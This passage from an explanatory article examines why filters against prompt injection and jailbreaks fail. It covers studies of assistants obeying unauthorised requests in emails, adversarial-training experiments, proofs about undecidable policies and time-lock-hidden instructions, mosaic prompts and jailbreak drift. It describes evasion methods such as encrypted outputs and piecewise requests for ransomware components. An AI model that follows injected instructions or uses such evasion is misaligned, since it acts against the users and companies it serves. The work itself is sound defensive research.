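This is a harsh test because the classifiers were trained on a different kind of text. A classifier trained on these pairs would probably be much better at spotting claims of authority, but it would also block the claims that are true.

The natural response is to give the filter more information. In the notation above, φ(*x*) becomes φ(*x*, *c*), where *c* is context such as the sender, the user's request and the company's rules. Two identical notes can then have different features. Another part of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's study suggests that this can work well. They built 100 email threads in which a colleague asked the assistant for two things, an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude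 Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates on the same emails fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

Assistants also carried out fewer unauthorized requests when they could see their earlier dealings with the sender. In 300 other scenarios, a user let the assistant handle certain requests from a particular sender, who later asked for something outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these later requests when it had no history and 7.0% when it could see the sender's earlier, legitimate requests. The rate fell less for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2% to 24.2%, and for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

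A model that has the context can still use it incorrectly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave their paired emails to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, together with the user's instructions. When the user had asked only for a summary, the model still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that did not. SecAlign, a version of the model with extra training against injections, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively. The general instructions did permit replies that followed verifiable company policy, but that hardly explains such high rates.

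Some of the context is also unavailable when the assistant has to decide. The assistant can't tell from an email whether the head of department approved the refund. A digital signature can show who sent a message, and the user can confirm a claim if the assistant stops to ask. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could make, and they give a proof for cases the available checks can't distinguish.

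A developer can cover infinitely many attacks with one rule if the filter can detect a feature that separates them from ordinary text. But if two notes are identical and only one is an attack, a filter without access to what distinguishes them will misclassify one. The unlimited number of possible attacks is therefore not enough to show that a filter will fail, unless it can also be shown that no distinguishing feature is available to the filter.

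### More attacks and more kinds of attack

Developers rarely specify the separating feature themselves. Instead, they collect attacks and train a model on them, hoping it will learn the feature. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a larger collection of attacks produced a worse defence. This suggests that the number of attacks is not the main obstacle.

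Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to try to hijack Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They ran each tool on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on PISmith's successful attacks and another on RL-Hammer's, and tested both copies on 40 hard tasks, using three attacks that neither copy had been trained on.

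| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks hijacked (of 560) | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hard tasks hijacked after retraining, by the most successful unseen attack (of 40) | 19 (47.5%) | 11 (27.5%) |

The copy that trained on 2,850 more attacks did worse. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose the 40 tasks from those on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model. The sample is also small. If the two copies were equally vulnerable, a gap of eight or more tasks would arise by chance about one time in ten, according to a test that treats the two sets of results as independent. The same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four setups, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The results are still only weak evidence that training on more attacks generally makes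 a defence worse, but they do count against assuming that it makes a defence better.

The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a technique that works, it tends to reuse it on task after task. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these checks measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that the tool could satisfy its check with changes as trivial as capitalization. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early in training. PISmith collected about 19 working attacks for every practice task it hijacked, and RL-Hammer about 23, which is consistent with this explanation.

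Repetition explains why 7,132 attacks might be no more useful than 4,282, but it is less clear why they should be worse. He and colleagues, who work at the same three universities, suggest in an earlier paper that an attack tool rewarded only for success gains nothing by switching from a technique that already works, and that a model trained on the results learns narrow rules tied to those few techniques. In a pilot experiment, they added attacks from RL-Hammer, which were concentrated on two templates, to a set of standard attacks and retrained the same small model. The success rate of one family of attacks absent from the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

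He and colleagues present this as a failure to generalise, but their other results are more mixed. Across all the unseen fixed attacks, the average success rate fell from 33.3% for the unprotected model to 19.6% for the retrained one. The training evidently helped against new attacks overall, but left the model slightly more exposed to one family. With no attack present, the share of ordinary tasks the model completed also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

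They then tried rewarding the attack tool for using techniques that differed from those in its earlier attacks. Over five rounds with this reward, the success rate of an unseen attack against the retrained models fell from 50.0% to 20.0%. Without the reward, it rose from 20.0% to 25.0%. The trends favour variety, but the two runs started far apart and finished within five percentage points of each other. *GPT-Red* (2026), an OpenAI paper on automated attacks, also lists variety as a design goal, on the grounds that one varied attacker can replace many specialised ones in training.

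PIPETTE, the system the November researchers built, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for techniques it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. According to Zorz, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against the two small models trained this way less than 0.5% of the time on average. But attackers who could revise their text around 250 times hijacked up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks on the three models tested against them. The training did not make the agent noticeably more cautious. Without an attack, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, against 61.86% for the original.

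Since PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the agent's reasoning, we can't tell from these figures how much the variety contributed. The pilot by He and colleagues suggests that the reasoning matters a lot. When they kept adversarial training and added a check against the user's task, the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.19%. Such a check relies on the user's request, which the writer of a hostile email cannot alter.

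If developers apply the check strictly, it can block actions the user wants. He and colleagues ask the agent to justify every planned action from the user's task alone, not from instructions in the material it has read. This would protect the company that keeps its drafts from the outside guest. At the other company, the user asked the assistant to deal with any notes on the invitation, but only the note specifies which file to delete, so the check would block the deletion.

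## What has been proved about the limits of filters?

Suppose a filter has all the context it needs and a precise policy under which every text is either forbidden or permitted. The filter may still be bound to make mistakes, because for some policies no algorithm can always work out which texts are forbidden. Logicians have known about such undecidable problems since the 1930s, and since 2023 several researchers have used their theorems and some cryptography to prove limits on filters for language models. These limits are real but narrower than they sound. NIST announced one of the proofs in June 2026, but the proof does not support NIST's conclusion.

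### Decidable and undecidable policies

A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given text breaks it. A ban on the word "lottery" is decidable because a program can read the text once and look for the word. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that some rules about context are just as easy to check, such as a ban on one word unless another specified word immediately follows it.

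Policies about what a program does can be much harder to enforce. Language models write programs, and a company might want to block any program that would ever delete its customer records. No algorithm can always identify these programs. This follows from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will finish.

Suppose an algorithm H could read the text of any program and correctly predict whether the program finishes when given its own text as input. A programmer could then write a contrary program that applies H to any program text it receives, runs forever if H predicts that the program finishes, and stops if H predicts that it runs forever. When the contrary program receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts. H's prediction is therefore wrong, so H cannot exist.

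For any program M, one can write a second program that simulates M running on M's own text, without touching the customer records, and deletes them all if M finishes. A filter that always determined correctly whether such programs delete the records would therefore also determine whether M finishes on its own text, which no algorithm can do for every M.

The argument holds for any harmful act, not only deletion. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that every property of the results programs return is undecidable, unless all programs have the property or none do. Amer and colleagues prove a version of Rice's theorem for the actions that programs perform, because a program can do damage without returning a result.

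The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or of its behavior over a fixed number of initial steps. A ban on programs that delete records within their first million steps is decidable, because a filter can run each program for a million steps on a machine with no real records and check whether it tries to delete any. The theorem rules out only an algorithm that is right about every program, so individual programs can still be easy to judge. For example, a two-line program that adds two numbers clearly deletes nothing.

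In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied Rice's theorem to filters that judge the programs a language model reads or writes. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because computers have limited memory and models produce outputs of limited length. But they argue that the problem is also hard in practice, as it is in malware detection, where malware writers actively try to avoid being detected.

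### When an exact filter exists

Amer and colleagues work out what undecidability means for a filter on a model's outputs. In their set-up, a language model *G* takes a prompt *u* and some random choices *r*, and produces an output *w* = *G*(*u*, *r*). The policy is a set *B* of forbidden outputs. The filter *F* is an algorithm that receives the prompt and the output, then blocks or passes the output. An exact filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For their main theorem, they also assume that the model can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices.

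Under that assumption, Theorem 1 has two parts:

- (a) An exact filter exists if and only if the policy *B* is decidable.
- (b) If *B* is undecidable, every filter gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. A filter that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and a filter that passes every permitted output also passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

Half of part (a) is immediate. If *B* is decidable, the filter can run the algorithm that decides it and block whatever is forbidden.

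For the other half, suppose an exact filter *F* exists and someone wants to know whether a text *w* is forbidden. *F* takes a prompt as well as a text, and it only has to be right about texts that the model could output from that prompt. So they first run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, in some fixed order, until it outputs *w*. This search always ends, because every text is a possible output. They then give *F* that prompt and *w*, and *F* classifies *w* correctly. The search followed by *F* is therefore an algorithm that decides *B*.

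For part (b), the same search gives any filter's verdict on every text. If only finitely many of these verdicts were wrong, a programmer could store those texts in a table and reverse the verdict on each. This would give an algorithm that decides *B*, which is impossible if *B* is undecidable. So infinitely many verdicts are wrong. A filter that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones, and a filter that passes every permitted output must also pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

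The proof applies to any algorithm used as a filter, including another language model, so a better filter would have the same limit. Changing the policy that the filter enforces might remove the limit, and sometimes a small change is enough.

| Policy | Exact filter for outputs of any length? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase from a given list | Yes | One pass through the text is enough |
| No program that deletes records in its first million steps | Yes | The filter can run the program for a million steps |
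| No program that ever deletes records | No | Rice's theorem |
| No false statement about whole numbers that uses only addition | Yes | A known algorithm decides all such statements |
| No false statement about whole numbers that uses addition and multiplication | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem |

A control that monitors a program's actions as it runs and can stop any of them also avoids the problem with deletion, because it doesn't have to predict anything.

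The theorem doesn't cover real models, because their outputs have a maximum length. With a length limit, only finitely many outputs are forbidden, and a table listing them all would be an exact filter. However, Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce a correct filter for every length limit it is given. If one could, anyone could find out whether a text was forbidden by building the filter for texts of that length, and the policy would be decidable. For a particular product, the exact filter might be simple or might require an impractical amount of computation, and the theorem doesn't settle which.

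A filter that makes infinitely many errors can also be one that rarely errs in ordinary use. For any model, some finite set of outputs accounts for, say, 99.9% of what it produces in ordinary use. A filter could pass the permitted outputs in that set and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden output through, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for every policy, decidable or not, although no general method can build it for undecidable policies. Theorem 1 therefore gives no lower bound on a filter's average error.

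A low average error is less reassuring if the filter misses some forbidden outputs and an attacker is looking for them. Suppose an attacker accounts for a share α of all uses, each of these uses gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and each such output costs at least λ. Then the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. If α is 1%, σ is 20% and λ is $1,000, the loss averages at least $2 per use, however well the filter works for everyone else. But the theorem does not give values for α, σ and λ, and the same calculation applies to decidable policies.

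### Outputs in code, and outputs in pieces

Another result from Glukhov and colleagues does apply to outputs of limited length. It starts from the idea that encrypting a text does not change its meaning for someone who can decrypt it. If a policy forbids instructions for tax fraud, they argue, it should also forbid an encrypted copy that the recipient can decrypt. More generally, if a text *y* is forbidden and *g* is any invertible transformation that the recipient knows how to undo, then *g*(*y*) must be forbidden too.

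They also assume that the model can apply any transformation the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which ones the user can undo. The policy must then permit everything or nothing. Suppose it forbids some text *y* and permits another text *z*. One invertible transformation swaps *y* and *z* and leaves all other texts alone. When the filter receives *z*, the model may have started with *y* and applied the swap, and the user may know how to reverse it. So the policy must forbid *z*, which contradicts the assumption that it permits *z*.

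The proof is correct, but its assumptions are hard to meet. In the caterer's case, "Lunch is confirmed for Thursday" could be code for a list of forty guests. But anyone who can write that code already has the names, so the model's reply reveals nothing new. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that real attackers seldom know the output in advance, and so need a general method such as encryption. A filter can block encrypted text, like other encoded attacks, if the developer accepts more false alarms.

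The model also has to carry out the transformation accurately. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that language models often made arithmetic mistakes, but that a model with a code interpreter could avoid them. The theorem covers only filters that judge the output alone. A filter that also read the user's instructions might find the transformation described there, but Glukhov and colleagues reply that such instructions amount to a program, so judging them in general leads back to Rice's theorem.

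Amer and colleagues explain that this theorem is compatible with the point that a table can decide any finite set of outputs, because the two results use different kinds of policy. Their policy is a fixed set of texts, which a filter can look up in a table. The policy in Glukhov's theorem depends on what the recipient can decode, and a filter can't learn which codes the recipient knows from a table of texts.

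A user can also get something forbidden by asking for it in permitted pieces, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its components have innocent uses, such as the file encryption in backup software. A user could ask for each component in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards. Even an exact filter would allow every component if it checks one output at a time, because each is permitted.

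Mosaic prompts are more useful to experts than to novices because the user needs to know how to put the pieces together. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, using measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A developer could also restrict the model to a list of approved outputs, but this would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

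### When the filter is faster than the model

An exact filter may exist but be too slow to use. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. A puzzle can be made quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation, and using more computers at once doesn't speed this up. In the original version, the solver squares a number *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. If *n* = 55, *t* = 1,000 and the starting number is 2, the first four results are 4, 16, 36 and 31, and the solver has to continue to the thousandth.

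The puzzle's maker knows that 55 = 5 × 11, and so can replace the exponent 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which is 16. Raising 2 to the 16th power takes four squarings, and the answer is 31. Anyone can factor 55, so a real puzzle uses a number too large to factor. Its security also depends on there being no other way to speed up the squaring, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

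Ball and colleagues use the puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in an ordinary-looking prompt. They start with a program that writes typical user prompts, using random bits to make many arbitrary choices, such as whether to begin with "Hi" or "Hello". They replace the random bits with an encrypted instruction and a time-lock puzzle whose solution is the key. These bits look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the prompts look like any others. From an existing model, they then construct a special model that recovers the bits from the wording of a prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. On ordinary prompts, it almost always behaves exactly like the original model.

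A fast filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. It therefore blocks almost the same share of these attacks as of ordinary prompts. If δ is the small difference between the two shares, then

miss rate ≥ 1 − false alarm rate − δ

A fast filter that blocks 4% of ordinary prompts would miss about 96% of the attacks. Unlike Theorem 1, this result gives a lower bound on a filter's error rate, but it holds only for attacks on a model built to be vulnerable to them.

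The obstacle here is the filter's limited computing time, since a filter with as much time as the model could solve the puzzle and find the instruction. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would be pointless, because a developer who had a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use it in place of the model.

An alternative that takes less computation might be to let the model solve the puzzle and then check its output. This works if harmful outputs are easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues prove that it can fail if they are hard to recognise, even if the filter has more time than the model. The proof again uses an artificial case, in which an output's harmfulness depends on a puzzle hidden in its wording. They mention in passing a perhaps more realistic example, a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients.

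Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the attacker uses a public key that belongs to the model. These hold against much slower filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker. The paper also shows that some hidden instructions would survive a filter that rewrites suspicious prompts instead of blocking them, provided that a sufficiently robust method exists for watermarking a model's text.

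They conclude from these results that developers cannot make AI safe with filters that have no access to a model's internal workings. This conclusion goes further than their theorems, which show only that no method can supply a fast and accurate filter for every possible model. A particular model may still have a good one. They admit that their models are contrived, but point out that security flaws have looked contrived before. In 2016, attackers used such a flaw in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, to steal more than $60 million.

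The comparison is a reason to take the result seriously, but it is not evidence that any current model decodes hidden puzzles. Even without such puzzles, attackers can already exploit encodings and less common languages that a model understands but a filter that uses less compute does not.

### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

Vassilev published his proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST announced that the proof implies there will always be some prompt that gets an AI system to disregard its rules. The preprint's abstract and NIST's announcement both present the result as an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, though the published article's abstract does not mention Gödel. Gödel proved that if an algorithm can list the axioms of a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in that system.

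Vassilev uses a later version, which Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. A text of a million a's has a very short program, but a text of a million randomly chosen letters almost certainly does not. Chaitin showed that for any sound system of axioms, there is a number *n* such that the system cannot prove, for any particular text, that the text's shortest program is longer than *n* bits. Yet this is true of infinitely many texts.

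The proof relies on a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some text needs a program of more than a million bits to output it, and then outputs that text. If this search program were 50,000 bits long and found such a proof, it would output the text itself, so the proved statement would be false. A sound system can't prove something false, so the search never succeeds.

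In the preprint linked from NIST's record of the article, Vassilev applies this argument to a policy. He considers the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The set is infinite, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt. For a prompt *x* in this set, he considers the statement that every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n*. By Chaitin's argument, some of these statements are true, but no guardrail can verify them. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

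That conclusion does not follow. A filter has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden, but the unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output the prompt. Before the proof, Vassilev suggests that the unprovable truth could be that *x* is an adversarial prompt the policy rejects, but the proof never deals with a truth of that sort.

The ban on the word "lottery" is a counterexample. Infinitely many messages contain the word, so Vassilev's theorem applies to the ban. For some long, random-looking message that contains "lottery", the guardrail cannot prove that no short program outputs the message, but it will still block the message because the word is there.

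The search program in the preprint also has a problem. It goes through every forbidden prompt up to a given length before moving on to longer ones, so it needs a way to identify which prompts of that length are forbidden. If an algorithm can always do this for a policy, the policy is decidable and therefore has an exact filter. Vassilev could probably repair this step by having the program list forbidden prompts in another order, but the repaired proof would still concern the length of programs.

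The theorem doesn't account for false alarms either. No prompt can get past a filter that blocks everything, so a proof that every filter can be evaded must assume that the filter lets some prompts through. Theorem 1 assumes that the filter passes every permitted output, and shows that if the policy is undecidable, the filter also passes infinitely many forbidden ones. Even then, there may be a proof that each forbidden text is forbidden. If a program deletes customer records, for example, a log of its run up to the deletion proves that it does. But there are safe programs that no verifier can prove safe.

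Vassilev has a separate theorem for real systems, where the context window limits prompt length. According to the theorem, there is a true statement that the guardrail cannot verify. The proof considers two cases. In one, short programs can output all the forbidden prompts, so the statement that no short program can output a given prompt is false for each of them. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the guardrail does not verify the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement, and a guardrail should not verify a false one.

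The other case repeats Chaitin's argument, which requires the search program to be shorter than *n*. But the search program has to include the guardrail. Since the set of prompts is finite, a guardrail could contain a table of every true statement of the relevant form, and the search program would then be longer than *n*.

A filter could be exact if it used a table of every forbidden prompt that fits in the context window. Nobody could build that table, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of a million tokens is a 1 followed by five million zeros. Vassilev is right that no organisation could test every prompt a model accepts. But the size of the set alone doesn't rule out a workable exact filter, because a short rule can cover a very large set.

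Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's work and has a similar gap. Hasan proves that, for large *n*, no sound verifier can prove both that a case complies with a policy and that every program that outputs a description of the case is longer than *n* bits. Hasan infers that no verifier can certify all the compliant cases above a given level of complexity. But a verifier may be able to prove compliance without proving anything about complexity. If the policy requires an output to end in an even digit, the verifier only has to check the last digit, however complex the rest of the output is.

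Vassilev's practical advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the guardrails does not depend on the proof. Both he and NIST stress that the proof does not show attackers how to find prompts that work. Theorem 1 does not show this either, because it proves that a filter makes errors but does not identify them.

### From outputs and jailbreaks to injections

Most of these results concern outputs or jailbreaks. In Glukhov's theorem, the user wants the forbidden output and knows how to decode it, whereas the victim of an indirect injection does not want it. Ball and colleagues also write about malicious users, but their proof for fast filters does not depend on who wrote the prompt. The proof would also cover an instruction hidden in an email, provided that the assistant was one of their specially built models.

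Theorem 1 is easy to adapt to inputs. An exact input filter exists if and only if the set of forbidden inputs is decidable. The proof is shorter than for outputs because it doesn't require searching for a matching prompt. The assumption that every text can occur is also more plausible for inputs, because an attacker can send any text, at least if length is unlimited.

It is much less clear that the set of injections is undecidable. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can identify every message that would lead a recipient to do harm if that recipient carries out any program encoded in a message, exactly and with no limit on time or memory. They warn that an agent does not meet this description merely because it reads documents and is vulnerable to prompt injection.

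Some definitions of injection are clearly decidable if the assistant always stops. Suppose a company forbids any email that would make its assistant try to send a file to an outside address. A filter could run a copy of the assistant on each email, with the same context and random choices but no real mailbox, and see whether the copy tries to send a file. This filter would need about as much computation as the assistant itself, which is what Ball and colleagues want to avoid.

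The filter would also block some emails the user wanted the assistant to act on, such as a client's request for a signed contract, because the test run predicts what the assistant will do but not whether the sender was entitled to ask for it.

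## What happens to a filter when meanings and attacks change?

A filter can get worse without anyone altering it. The proofs about exact filters assume a fixed policy, and a test result describes only the texts in the test. If a company measures a miss rate of 2% in January, the rate could be quite different in October because the attacks, the language, the company's rules or the model behind the filter may have changed. Whether retraining helps depends on which of these changed.

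### Four kinds of change

Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the next input is the text *x*, and *p*(*y*|*x*) for the probability that *y* is the correct label of that text, where *y* is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless input. A filter *f* gives each text a verdict *f*(*x*), and

error rate = Σ *p*(*x*) × P(*y* ≠ *f*(*x*), given *x*)

where the sum runs over all possible texts.

If only *p*(*x*), the distribution of incoming texts, changes, the filter's verdict on any given text is as good as it was before. The error rate rises because more of the incoming texts are ones the filter would always have got wrong. If *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability that a given text belongs to each class, changes, some verdicts that used to be right become wrong. Some old labelled examples then have the wrong label and should not be reused for retraining, whereas they all stay correct if only *p*(*x*)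 changes.

| Change | Example | Inputs that arrive | Correct label of a given input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of attacks | Attackers drop one technique and take up another | Change | Usually stays the same |
| The senses of words | "Snowflake" becomes an insult | Usually change | Changes for some texts |
| The policy or its interpretation | A company starts to keep all drafts for seven years | May stay the same | Changes |
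| The model behind the filter | A company replaces its assistant | May stay the same at first | Depends on how the policy defines an attack |

A policy change can make an acceptable message unacceptable overnight. If the company adopts its seven-year rule on 1 July, the calendar note about deleting a draft agenda is acceptable on 30 June and breaks the policy a day later, even if the same colleague sends the same words.

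Replacing the model can change which emails a filter should block, depending on the policy. If the policy forbids all instructions from outsiders, the correct labels stay the same. But if it forbids any email that would make the assistant send a file to an outside address, the correct label changes for every email that only the old or only the new assistant would obey.

A change in the mix of attacks can also alter *p*(*y*|*x*) if the text alone doesn't determine the label. In the earlier example, one copy in five of "Please forward this to the accounts team" was an attack. If attackers start sending it four times as often while colleagues send it at the same rate, half the copies are attacks. The sentence still means the same thing, but the best verdict for a filter that reads only the sentence may now be different.

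### A detector trained on one month of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures how a changing mix of attacks affects a filter. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless queries come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and communities, and the researchers relabelled them by hand because the original labels were unreliable.

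The other 3,000 are partly simulated. JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted for the ones that worked. From archived copies of the site, Piet and colleagues recovered the daily votes for 76 jailbreak texts. They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day, assuming that half of all users pick whatever is popular and the other half pick whatever is gaining votes fastest. Each text was a reusable template, so they filled it with a different harmful request each time.

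The detector, a small language model with three billion parameters, was trained on the first month of data and then not updated. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It was still useful at the end, when it caught 94.5% of jailbreaks.

### Training a filter on its own verdicts

One remedy is to have people label the new prompts each week and retrain the detector on them. In Piet and colleagues' test, this cut the miss rate for the whole period to 0.3%, compared with about 4% for the detector they never retrained. But labelling every prompt by hand would be far too expensive for a real service.

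They therefore tried self-training. Each week, the existing detector labelled the new prompts, and they retrained it on those labels as if the labels were correct. After the first month, the detector needed no human labels. The miss rate was again 0.3%, with the false alarm rate still at 0.1%.

A filter can learn about new attacks from its own verdicts if the attacks change gradually. Suppose it blocks any text that scores 0.5 or more. It scores last month's jailbreaks at 0.9 and this week's reworded version at 0.7, and it would score the next version, which attackers haven't written yet, at 0.4. The filter correctly labels this week's version as an attack and trains on it, so the next version may score 0.6 instead. If attackers had skipped straight to that version, the filter would have labelled it harmless and trained on its own mistake.

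Self-training therefore needs attacks to change in small steps, and it needs a filter that is accurate to begin with. Piet and colleagues found that it did much worse if the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month. It could no longer reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so they compared miss rates at 0.3%:

| Retraining after a one-week start | With human labels | With the detector's own labels |
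|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Monthly | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Every two months | 0.4% | 4.5% |

A detector trained only on the same first week missed 4.5% of jailbreaks, so retraining every two months on its own labels gained nothing. At a false alarm rate of 1%, self-training made the detector worse. It missed 2.5% of jailbreaks even with weekly retraining, compared with 2.0% without any. The researchers ran each variation only once, so the small differences may be noise, but the gap between training on human labels and training on the detector's own is too wide to dismiss.

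Saving money on the training data also made the detector less accurate. Piet and colleagues went back to a full month of human labels but retrained each week on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the miss rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly higher than with no retraining.

Self-training fails most clearly when an attack is unlike any earlier one. Piet and colleagues generated jailbreaks with two automated methods absent from their data, including the gradient-based search that Zou's team published in 2023. The self-trained detector caught 12% of the jailbreaks from the gradient-based search and 9% of those from the other method. If these attacks had arrived in its weekly data, it would have labelled most of them harmless.

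For such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that judges a prompt by its effect on the model instead of its wording. If the model gives a harmful reply, the monitor separates the request from the text around it, the wrapper, and tries the wrapper on ten other forbidden requests. If the wrapper draws at least five kinds of harmful reply, it counts as a jailbreak. The monitor caught 59% and 40% of the automated attacks. On the main data it was less accurate than the detector, catching 81.5% of all jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply.

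The monitor can recognise new attacks because, unlike the detector, it has access to the model's behaviour. This approach would be hard to apply to injections, which often lead to ordinary-looking actions and may work only within one task.

### How slowly do attacks change?

Piet and colleagues' best result supports the reasonable view that a filter can cope with drift without foreseeing new attacks, as long as it can keep up with them. *PP3D* (2025), from a neighbouring field, describes a detector that judges from a web page's appearance whether it is designed to manipulate visitors. Even without updates, it caught 97.8% of manipulative pages collected well after its training data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

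But the jailbreak data may make the problem look easier than it is. Piet and colleagues included only jailbreaks that people had written by hand, that fit in one message and that worked with any harmful request. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to get past it. Since 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from 76 texts, the pace of change in the data also depends on how well votes on a website reflect what people used. An attacker who tries something else as soon as a message is blocked can change methods faster than the data show.

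They also assumed that *p*(*y*|*x*) stays fixed, so a prompt that was a jailbreak in March is still one in December. This is sensible for their purpose, but it means that the rise from 0.2% to 5.5% reflects only a change in the mix of inputs. They did not test the effect of changes in meaning or policy.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 30,552 distinct injections in web pages that a browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. The mix of injections changed over that period. Role manipulation, in which the text tries to give the agent a new role, grew from 21.4% of injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026, while multi-stage chains fell from 27.7% to 24.2%.

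Chen and colleagues also counted combinations of technique, position on the page and goal that had not appeared in any earlier quarter.

| Quarter | Distinct injections | New combinations | New combinations per 1,000 injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 20.7 |
| January–March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 9.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 9.7 |
| July–21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 5.1 |

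They conclude that attacks keep diversifying. New combinations did appear in every quarter, but the last column shows that they became rarer. Some of this decline is inevitable, because the longer anyone collects attacks, the fewer combinations remain unseen. Still, the figures look more like a slow recombination of known parts, which self-training can follow, than a stream of unfamiliar attacks.

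A page entered the collection only if the agent's own classifier or a list of textual cues picked it out, and three language models then agreed, by at least four votes in six, that it contained an injection. An injection too novel for these checks to recognize would be missing from the data, so the collection probably understates how quickly attacks change, and we can't tell by how much.

The figures also don't measure how much worse a filter performs on the new mix. Each injection has a date, so someone could repeat the 2023 experiment by training a detector on one quarter's injections and testing it on the next quarter's.

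A company might also watch for changes in the mix of attacks before misses accumulate. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a stream of jailbreaks could still be coming from at least one known source. The test does not judge whether any single prompt is harmful. A company could use it to decide when to collect fresh labels. It wouldn't detect a new policy, since the stream may look the same before and after.

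### Words that gain new senses

There is little direct evidence on how changes in meaning affect injection filters. The closest evidence comes from content moderation, where people have tried for years to say forbidden things in words that a filter allows.

Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for English words that had gained a hateful sense and kept a harmless one. They started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive words and kept only those with both an offensive and a neutral definition in Wiktionary. Each word also had to appear in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then used a language model to judge the definitions, hiding the word so that its modern usage wouldn't influence the results. After further checks, 19 words remained, with 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory or hateful ones.

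Franzese and colleagues give "snowflake" as an example of a word with both an ordinary meaning and an insulting one. A filter based on the word alone must either block weather reports that use it or let the insult through. A filter that also uses the surrounding sentence can often distinguish the two meanings, but they point out that people deliberately exploit the ambiguity so that they can deny the insult afterwards.

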